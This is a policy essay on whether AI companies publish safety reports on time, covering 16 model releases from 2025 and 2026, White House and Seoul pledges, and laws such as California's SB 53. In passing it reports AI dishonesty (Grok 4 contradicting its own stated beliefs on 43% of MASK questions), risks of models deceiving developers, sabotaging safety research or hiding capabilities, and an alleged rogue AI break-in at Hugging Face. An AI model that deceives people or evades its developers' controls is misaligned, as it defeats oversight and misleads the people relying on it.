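The disputes over GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think suggest the theory that the reporting pledge is mostly precise and companies avoid it through one vague word in the scope clause. If the theory is right, a company publishes a report whenever the pledge clearly requires one, and fails to publish one only when it can argue that the model isn't "frontier", "significant" or "new", or that it hasn't really released the model yet.

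If the vague qualifier explains which reports are missing, companies should publish on time for models the pledges clearly cover, and late or missing reports should mostly involve models whose coverage is debatable. A late report on a model that its own maker calls a frontier release would count against this explanation, as would on-time reports on models that a company could easily have argued were exempt.

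At least four other explanations are possible, and they predict different things:

1. Nobody enforces the pledges. Reports should then go missing for plainly covered models too, especially at companies that have little reputation for safety to lose.
2. Companies are racing each other. Delays should be worst when several of them launch models within a few weeks.
3. The politics changed. The administration that collected the White House pledges left office in January 2025, so reporting should have got worse from then on, whatever the model.
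4. The rest of the pledge is vague too. It has no deadline, no minimum level of detail, and an exception for results that would not be "responsible" to disclose. This should produce late and thin reports.

Several of these are probably true at once, so the useful question is how much the scope words add.

### Sixteen releases

The table below lists a non-random sample of 16 releases from 2025 and 2026. It includes the disputed releases and two models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose makers could have used similar arguments but published a card anyway. The rest are later flagships, one recent small model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and Meta's Llama 4.

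Coverage is "plain" if the company presented the model as a new, public release at or near the frontier, and "arguable" if the company had a serious case for exemption based on a scope word. A blank means the fact is unconfirmed, so a blank under "safety report" doesn't mean the company published nothing.

| Release | Launch | Safety report | Coverage | Company's reason for delay or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
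| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | | None | Arguable | Experimental model only |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 22 days later | Arguable | |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | Same day | Arguable | No delay |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | Arguable | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None, but some test results 30 days later | Arguable | Not a frontier model |
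| Llama 4 (Meta) | | | | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | Plain | None given |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Arguable | No delay |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Plain | No delay |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated (Google) | 12 February 2026 | 7 days later | Arguable | It ran on a model Google had already tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | Same day | Plain | No delay |
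| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2026 | Same day | Plain | No delay |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Published, day unconfirmed | Plain | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 September 2026 | Same day | Arguable | No delay |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 21 September 2026 | | Arguable | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October 2026 | Same day | Plain | No delay |

Gemini 4 Argon had two possible launch dates. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". It became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, the same date Google gives for the card. Counting from the announcement would make the card 13 days late, but most people could not use the model at that point.

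Grok 4.7 is harder to classify. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), calls it the company's most capable model for coding and knowledge work, built on a new, larger base model. Of the seven benchmarks in that post, Grok 4.7 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on three and loses on four. The Seoul definition requires that a model "matches" the most advanced models, and whether Grok 4.7 does depends on which tests count.

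Thirteen of the 16 rows have enough information to show whether the report was on time. Reports were late or missing in five of the eight arguable cases (63%). Among the five plain cases, only Grok 4's report was late (20%). The difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 releases are the plain ones, and 231 of them include at most one of the six late or missing reports. If coverage made no difference, a result this favorable to the theory would occur about 18% of the time.

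The result also depends on two debatable labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro is classed as "arguable" only because Google called it experimental, and the White House text has no exemption for experimental releases. Deep research is classed as "arguable" because OpenAI presented it as a tool, though the pledge covers reports on a "model or system". If both are counted as plain cases, reports were late or missing in three of seven plain cases and three of six arguable ones, and the gap between the groups nearly disappears.

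A deeper problem is that Google itself chose the label "experimental". A company that hasn't finished its report has a reason to call the launch experimental, or to describe a new model as a mode of an old one. In that case, the unfinished report would have caused the doubt about whether the pledge covers the model, rather than resulted from it as the theory claims.

Selection also makes the gap look bigger. The disputed releases are in the table because someone noticed a missing report and complained. Articles rarely cover minor models whose cards were published on time, so a complete list would probably contain many more releases like Gemini 3.8 Flash.

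Launch date separates prompt reports from late or missing ones better than coverage does. Five of the six reports on models launched before August 2025 were late or missing, compared with one of the seven on models launched from August 2025 on. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 2.5% of the time, though that figure is too low because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the dates. Grok 4 is the only plainly covered model launched before August 2025, so the table can't show whether Google or OpenAI would have reported promptly on such a model that spring.

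### Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration late on 9 July 2025. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Elon Musk told viewers that the model was at "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". He did not mention that the day before, the Grok chatbot had made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4 on 17 July. For *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked xAI whether a system card existed or would appear, but the company didn't reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer his question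 about which tests it had run.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. The card is marked "last updated", so an earlier version could have existed. That seems unlikely, because the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as xAI's first model card and says the company had "finally" published it alongside its policy on severe risks. The delay was at least eight days and probably the full 42, nearly twice as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

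No scope word could excuse this. In the card, xAI describes its models as ones that "push the frontier of AI capabilities" and claims new state-of-the-art results for Grok 4. The model was plainly new and publicly available. xAI had signed only the Seoul pledge, as Nolan points out, and that pledge lacks most of the scope words in the White House one. If those words were the main obstacle to good reporting, xAI should have had one of the better records.

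xAI did have one defense available, which is that the Seoul text sets no deadline. The company has therefore reported on Grok 4's capabilities, as it promised, and broke no express term by taking six weeks. But a missing deadline is a flaw in the rest of the pledge, so the case supports the fourth rival explanation as well as the first.

The card contained results that would have been useful to users in July. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where human experts score 22.1%, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer app. On a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols, where experts score 38.4%, it scored 47% through the API and 44% in the app. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and added filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

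Another result came from MASK, an honesty test that puts a model in a situation where lying would help, then asks for its view separately and checks whether the two answers conflict. Grok 4 contradicted its own stated beliefs on 43% of the questions, even though xAI ran the test with a system prompt that told the model to be honest. A business planning to use Grok 4 to deal with its customers would have wanted to know that figure before signing up.

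An August card is also a poor record of what people were using in July. xAI tested the versions "now available" to customers, and many of its safeguards were instructions in the system prompt, which a company can rewrite in minutes. xAI had already rewritten parts of that prompt soon after launch because Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering. Readers can't tell from the card whether the weapons filters were in place on the first day.

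xAI has published more cards since. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for a cheaper model close to Grok 4's level, bears the date 19 September 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed on 17 November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on 7 April 2026. A card for a model like Grok 4 Fast is more than a strict reading of "frontier" would require.

The pledge may not be why companies published the newer cards. At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework to state that it complies with California's law on frontier AI. Any card xAI has published since then could be a response to the law, and so could cards from the other companies in the table.

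### Llama 4 and thin cards

Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model family, would test a different part of the theory, because the complaint is that Meta published a thin card for it. Llama 4's row in the table is blank, so it isn't evidence for or against any of the explanations. But if the complaint is fair, the words "significant" and "frontier" can't be to blame, because they affect whether a company owes a card, not how much the card has to contain.

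The evidence on an earlier Meta model is firmer. Wang and colleagues gave the model that was Meta's flagship at the end of 2024 five of the seven points for public reporting. Meta had published safety evaluations but lost points on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing, two of the four things that the White House text requires in each report.

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap, since it left out the results of the tests for severe risks. Google's more recent *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes pages 21 to 31 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone, which is longer than the entire first card. Both documents would equally satisfy the pledge to "publish reports", because it sets no minimum.

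The exception for results that aren't "responsible" to disclose could hide further gaps. It covers dangerous capabilities, which readers most need to know about, and an outsider can't judge whether publishing a result would be irresponsible without seeing the result. None of the companies in the table publicly gave this reason for a late or missing report. But the text doesn't require a company to say when it uses the exception, so its effect is unknown.

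### What the White House scores show

The best systematic evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House signatories on 30 items worded directly from the commitments. For each company they collected blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They accepted only what the company itself had published, not leaks, news reports or outside analyses.

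The two initial scorers agreed on 75.6% of answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the answers were only yes or no. Two people who each said yes at random 53% of the time, roughly the share of yes answers in the final scores, would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

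The latest version of the study, in the proceedings of the 2025 AIES conference, gives an average score of 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. On the seven items about public reporting the average was higher, at 64%. The items themselves varied enormously:

| Public reporting item | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
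| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Anthropic was the only company to receive all seven points. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia received six, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere received five. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, received one.

Companies were much better at describing their products than at publishing the results of safety tests. A list of forbidden uses gives a company some legal protection, while adversarial tests cost money and can embarrass it. Weak enforcement would produce this pattern, since nobody penalises a company for leaving out the test results.

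The scores also offer a rough test of the scope words. The September 2023 pledge covers models that surpass the company's own best, so it usually applies to a new flagship, while the July pledge often does not. If scope decided who reports, the September signatories should have scored at least as well as the July ones. However, the eight September signatories earned 34 of 56 possible points for public reporting (61%), while the seven July signatories earned 37 of 49 (76%).

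The two groups also differ in ways that make this comparison less reliable. The first group included most of the companies that were already building frontier models and writing system cards, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better. Some September signatories, such as Palantir, are better known for products built on other companies' models. Still, a broader scope clause wasn't enough to produce more reporting.

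This evidence cannot settle whether vague scope words explain the missing reports, because the study scored only flagship models and arguments about "frontier" and "significant" are mostly about other models. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in 2024 without a safety report, the company's score would have been the same, because the scorers would still have looked at the flagship.

The study also used evidence only up to 31 December 2024, before any of the releases in the table. It recorded whether a document existed, not when it appeared, so a card published six weeks late would have earned the same point as one published on launch day, as long as it was out by the end of the year.

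### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded them on the American school scale, in six areas. The two areas closest to reporting are these:

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
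|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |

The grades for information sharing reveal little about system cards. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts, has signed the EU's code of practice, reports serious incidents, and answered the institute's own survey, as well as how it lobbies on AI laws. None measures whether safety reports came out on time, and the one on the Seoul commitments is about safety frameworks.

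The grades for risk assessment are more relevant, because they concern the tests behind the reports. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. They placed Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI because its model cards were less detailed. They also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. These criticisms concern thin testing and reporting at companies that had published model cards, and the words "significant" and "frontier" don't explain them.

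The index also tracks whether companies have published a safety framework, as they promised in Seoul. That promise applies to the company as a whole, so a signatory can't avoid it by calling a particular release old, minor or experimental. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, two years after both had signed (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai). A claim that they don't make frontier AI would be hard to reconcile with their signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

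Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at dangerous points. Some now make such steps depend on what competitors do. This is good evidence that competition erodes voluntary promises in general, but weaker evidence about reporting, because a company could lose its market position by pausing but would lose very little by publishing tests it has already run.

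### Which explanation fits best?

A change in politics could explain the first half of 2025, when most of the delays and omissions occurred. It doesn't fit what came after, because Google was publishing model cards on launch day by November 2025, under the same American administration.

For a similar reason, competition is a doubtful explanation for the missing reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 came out within about three weeks of each other in spring 2025, and two of the three releases led to disputes over missing reports. But companies have released models at least as quickly since then. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, which should have led to a run of late model cards if haste were the main cause, but at least the last model had its card on launch day.

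The lack of enforcement explains the Grok 4 case, the missing frameworks and the low scores for publishing safety tests. By itself it can't explain why OpenAI published a full card for GPT-4.5 and none for GPT-4.1 seven weeks later, since nobody was enforcing the pledge in either case. It may also explain the later improvement, because companies had more to lose from a missing report after the criticism of 2025 and with laws on the way. The timing fits, but the table can't separate the effect of new laws from that of bad publicity.

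Vagueness in the rest of the pledge is the most natural explanation for late and thin reports. Four of the six problem cases in the table were late, and in at least two of those a firm deadline would have left the companies little room to argue. OpenAI and xAI didn't publicly claim that deep research or Grok 4 was exempt. They published their reports later, which the text allows. So the theory's premise that the pledge is "otherwise precise" is wrong.

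The scope words therefore play a smaller role, but they still matter. Only two releases in the table never got a card, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro. It was arguable whether the pledges covered either model, and both companies cited a limit on scope. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", and Google called Gemini 2.0 Pro "experimental". Google also made a scope argument for two of the late reports. Companies seem to use arguable scope words as an excuse when they want to skip a report altogether.

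The reason a company gives for not publishing a report may not be the actual reason. OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT-4.5 and still published a system card, so its decision must have depended on something else.

The table suggests that reports are more often missing when a pledge only arguably covers the model, but that even plain coverage doesn't guarantee a prompt report. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on 13 releases from three companies, eight of them from Google, with no dated reports from Anthropic or Meta. Adding just two plainly covered models with late reports would raise that group's failure rate from 20% to 43%, not far below the 63% for arguable cases.

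## How laws replaced the qualifiers with numbers and definitions

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and made much of the reporting pledge a legal duty. A company that trains a frontier model must now publish a report on it by the day it deploys the model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules under the AI Act.

Like anyone trying to apply the White House pledge, lawmakers had to decide how powerful a model must be to need a report, what counts as releasing it, and when an updated model needs a new report. California's law sets a numerical threshold for power and defines release, but it largely lets companies decide which updates require a new report.

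### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A top AI chip from 2023 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time while data is transferred.

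Because the threshold is fixed, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model" under the law regardless of its age or how many other models are better.

A company can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages, because the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, which is below the threshold. If it then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to teach the model to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered.

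To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Making it available to one customer is enough, since the definition doesn't mention the public, general availability or finished products. The only exception is for giving a model to someone whose main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it.

A developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model no later than the moment it deploys the model. The same goes for a "substantially modified" version of an older one. Every developer of a frontier model has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must also summarise four things:

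- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework for that model

A system card or model card that contains this information is enough.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company could comply with the law without reporting on much more ordinary problems, such as bias, factual errors and most jailbreaks, which a report under the White House pledge should cover.

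California's law is stricter than the White House text about what companies leave out. The White House text lets a company withhold a test result without telling anyone that it exists. In California, companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

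The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that publishes no report breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a committee hearing on 11 September 2025, lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

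### Would the law have settled the disputed cases?

SB 53 did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was in force when Google updated Deep Think in February 2026. The table applies the law's terms to all three releases as if it had been in force for each.

| Release | More than 10²⁶ operations? | Date of deployment | New or substantially modified? |
|---|---|---|---|
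| GPT-4.1 | Unpublished | 14 April 2025 at the latest | New |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Unpublished | 25 March 2025 | New |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | Unpublished | 12 February 2026 | Probably substantially modified |

Under the legal definition, OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" only if training it took no more than 10²⁶ operations. The company could no longer rely on the arguments that o3 was smarter or that GPT-4.1 had no new modalities. OpenAI has not published how many operations the training took.

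That defense might well succeed. OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 its largest language model seven weeks earlier, which suggests that GPT-4.1 took less computation, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's total either. GPT-4.1's total also depends on whether OpenAI built it by further training an earlier model, because the earlier model's computation would then count too.

The law would at least settle some of the smaller arguments. Developers using an API are third parties, so OpenAI could not claim that an API release isn't a deployment. The deployment date is slightly less certain, because developers could already use GPT-4.1 under a code name for two weeks before the launch. OpenAI could say that this was mainly an evaluation. In that case, the report was due on 14 April, and a page of test results in May would have been too late.

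Google's "experimental" label would protect it much less under SB 53. The law's exception for evaluation depends on the *primary* purpose of making the model available. Google might rely on that exception because it said it was collecting feedback on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But once it had opened the model to all its free users, most of those hundreds of millions of people were presumably using it to write, code and look things up, so it would be hard to show that evaluation was the primary purpose.

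Under SB 53, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a violation if the model was above the compute threshold. The card would have been 22 days late, whereas the White House pledge sets no deadline. It would also have been incomplete, because the law requires large developers to summarise their results for severe risks, and Google left those out until it published a longer card 12 days later.

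The updated Deep Think is harder to classify. Google deployed it by making it available to paying subscribers. The law counts only the computation used for training, so letting a model think for longer doesn't bring it closer to the 10²⁶ threshold. But Google's later pages indicate that the update ran on what became Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google based on Gemini 3 Pro. If so, the computation used in both stages of training would count.

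Google would then owe a report on 12 February if the model was "substantially modified". The law does not define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. In Google's framework at the time, the test was "a material increase in performance", which the update very likely met. If Google also uses that test for SB 53, the card it published on 19 February was a week late.

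Two months later, Google narrowed its test by adding a condition about whether it believes the change undermines its earlier risk assessment. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. So a company can reduce the number of updates it has to report on by rewriting its framework.

### New York and the European Union

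New York's RAISE Act, as amended, borrows most of California's terms, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the duty to publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups the act with the California and Illinois laws as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

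The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable or widely used enough.

The Act contains broad duties to evaluate such models and reduce their risks. The details about reports are in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

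| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵, plus any the Commission designates |
| Who receives the report | The public | The public | The Commission's AI Office |
| What is public | The report, apart from redactions | The report, apart from redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
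| What triggers a new report | A substantially modified version | A substantially modified version | Changes that materially undermine the earlier case for the model's safety |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the code, a company should give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report immediately. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months, even if no single change was large enough to require an update.

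The EU system gives the regulator more information than any reader of an American system card will get, but it gives the public less. A European user who wants to know whether Google tested a model before launch may find only a summary, or nothing, even though Google has complied in full. The system works if the AI Office reads the reports closely and acts on them, which outsiders can't easily judge.

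Under the American laws, anyone can see whether a report is missing, but the state doesn't have to check the contents of those that are published.

### What a number fixes and what it misses

A compute threshold avoids arguments about which benchmarks matter. Lawyers for OpenAI and the state could disagree for years about whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier, but they should agree on how many operations its training took if both can see the records. A company can also work out before training whether a model will be covered, and plan its tests accordingly.

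Outsiders rarely see the records, but they can roughly estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six represents about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to adjust the model afterwards. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold.

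A critic whose estimate of the training data could be off by a third therefore can't tell whether the law applies. Most companies publish neither figure for their leading models, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot to the total. A rough estimate is good enough for a model far above the line, but it can't settle whether the law covers a model like GPT-4.1, the kind that companies and critics argue about.

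To deal with this problem, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider how simple a definition is to apply, whether a company can tell in advance if it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. But the department can only advise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces.

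The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving readers the information they need. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. If the list is up to date, readers could use it to check whether a model is covered without knowing its exact compute.

A threshold can also miss dangerous models. As training methods improve, companies need less computation to reach the same ability. Suppose a model that can help with serious cyberattacks takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and that the requirement halves every year. A year from now, the same ability would take 10²⁶ operations, which no longer exceeds the threshold. The law would cover the first company to build such a model but not those that later did so with 10²⁶ operations or fewer.

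Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, makes it easier to stay below SB 53's training compute threshold. The law's text gives no clear reason to count the large model's training compute towards the small model's total, because the small model is arguably a new model and not a modification of the large one.

California's lawmakers knowingly accepted this risk. They wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold.

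This was a reasonable trade-off. A lower threshold would cover many ordinary models, as the growing number of models above the EU's threshold shows, and a threshold based on capability would revive the dispute over benchmarks. But "below the threshold" describes only how much compute was used to train a model, which is very little evidence of whether the model is safe.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

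The first public test of SB 53 came in the law's second month. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 with a full safety report, but the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken the law by failing to follow its own safety framework.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. OpenAI had rated a new model High in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating called for special safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

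According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI responded that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify that wording. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

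The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The group also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model.

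Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode co-sponsored the bill and has an interest in strict enforcement, but Calvin was not alone in this view.

The critics have the better case on timing. When a company finds that a new model may break one of its rules, and then explains in that model's safety report that the rule meant something narrower, it is hard to tell whether the company has clarified the rule or changed it. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's reading was wrong, because OpenAI may have drafted its framework badly and sincerely meant what it now says.

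Under SB 53, a company accused of making a misleading statement about its framework has a defense if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such defense for failing to comply with the framework itself. In that case, a court would have to decide what the framework's wording required. Ambiguous wording might help OpenAI, but good faith alone should not be enough to excuse a violation.

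No court has been asked to decide. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The dispute matters because reporting still depends on vague words. In the pledges, those words were in a public scope clause that was the same for every signatory. Under SB 53, some of the most important words are in documents that each company writes and can revise. The meaning of "substantially modified" also depends on those documents, so a future dispute about a missing card could end the same way as this one.

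A company can dispute which models its framework's rules cover, even when the rules are precise. Gallagher describes how xAI set a limit in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding.

The law may also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a state can fine them for breaking a specific promise but not for omitting one. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's publication, considers the compliance framework much the thinner of the two. Anthropic says the voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice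 should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

Both accounts can be true. Keeping voluntary promises separate from legal obligations lets a company aim higher than the law without risking a fine if it falls short, but it also leaves the company's most detailed promises unenforceable. One argument for accepting this comes from the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites. Ball argues that AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to set the right standards, and that leaving the details to technical people is arguably a strength of SB 53.

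### Enforcement up to December 2026

California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The state has sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, but apparently under older laws.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the alleged violations as creating a public nuisance, making misleading statements about safety, gaining access to other people's systems by deception, and developing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

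SB 53 could still play a part because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The complaint also includes an accusation that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, which sounds much like a charge under SB 53. But these links don't make the suit an enforcement of SB 53 or a case about a missing system card.

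California concluded that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers had narrowed several of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The precise definitions made it easier to see that the law didn't apply to an event many people would have expected it to cover.

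Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

For anyone interested in the pledges, one advantage of the older laws is that a claim about misleading statements depends on what the company told the public and whether it was true, regardless of how much computation a model used or whether the company deployed it. If the suit succeeds on this point, companies will have more reason to worry about what they promised in 2023 and 2024, although a late system card would make a much weaker case than a cyberattack.

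Four private advocacy organisations took the same route in November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not seek SB 53's penalties because only the attorney general can do so.

Those penalties are also small for a large company. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a 700,000th of the company's value. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day without a report is a separate violation, which could greatly change the total. The lawsuit and the publicity would probably do a large company more harm than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

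Congress could override the state laws. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law preempt state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. Neither the recommendations nor the voluntary framework changes the law, and SB 53 was still in effect in November, when the Carnegie report advised California on how to implement it.

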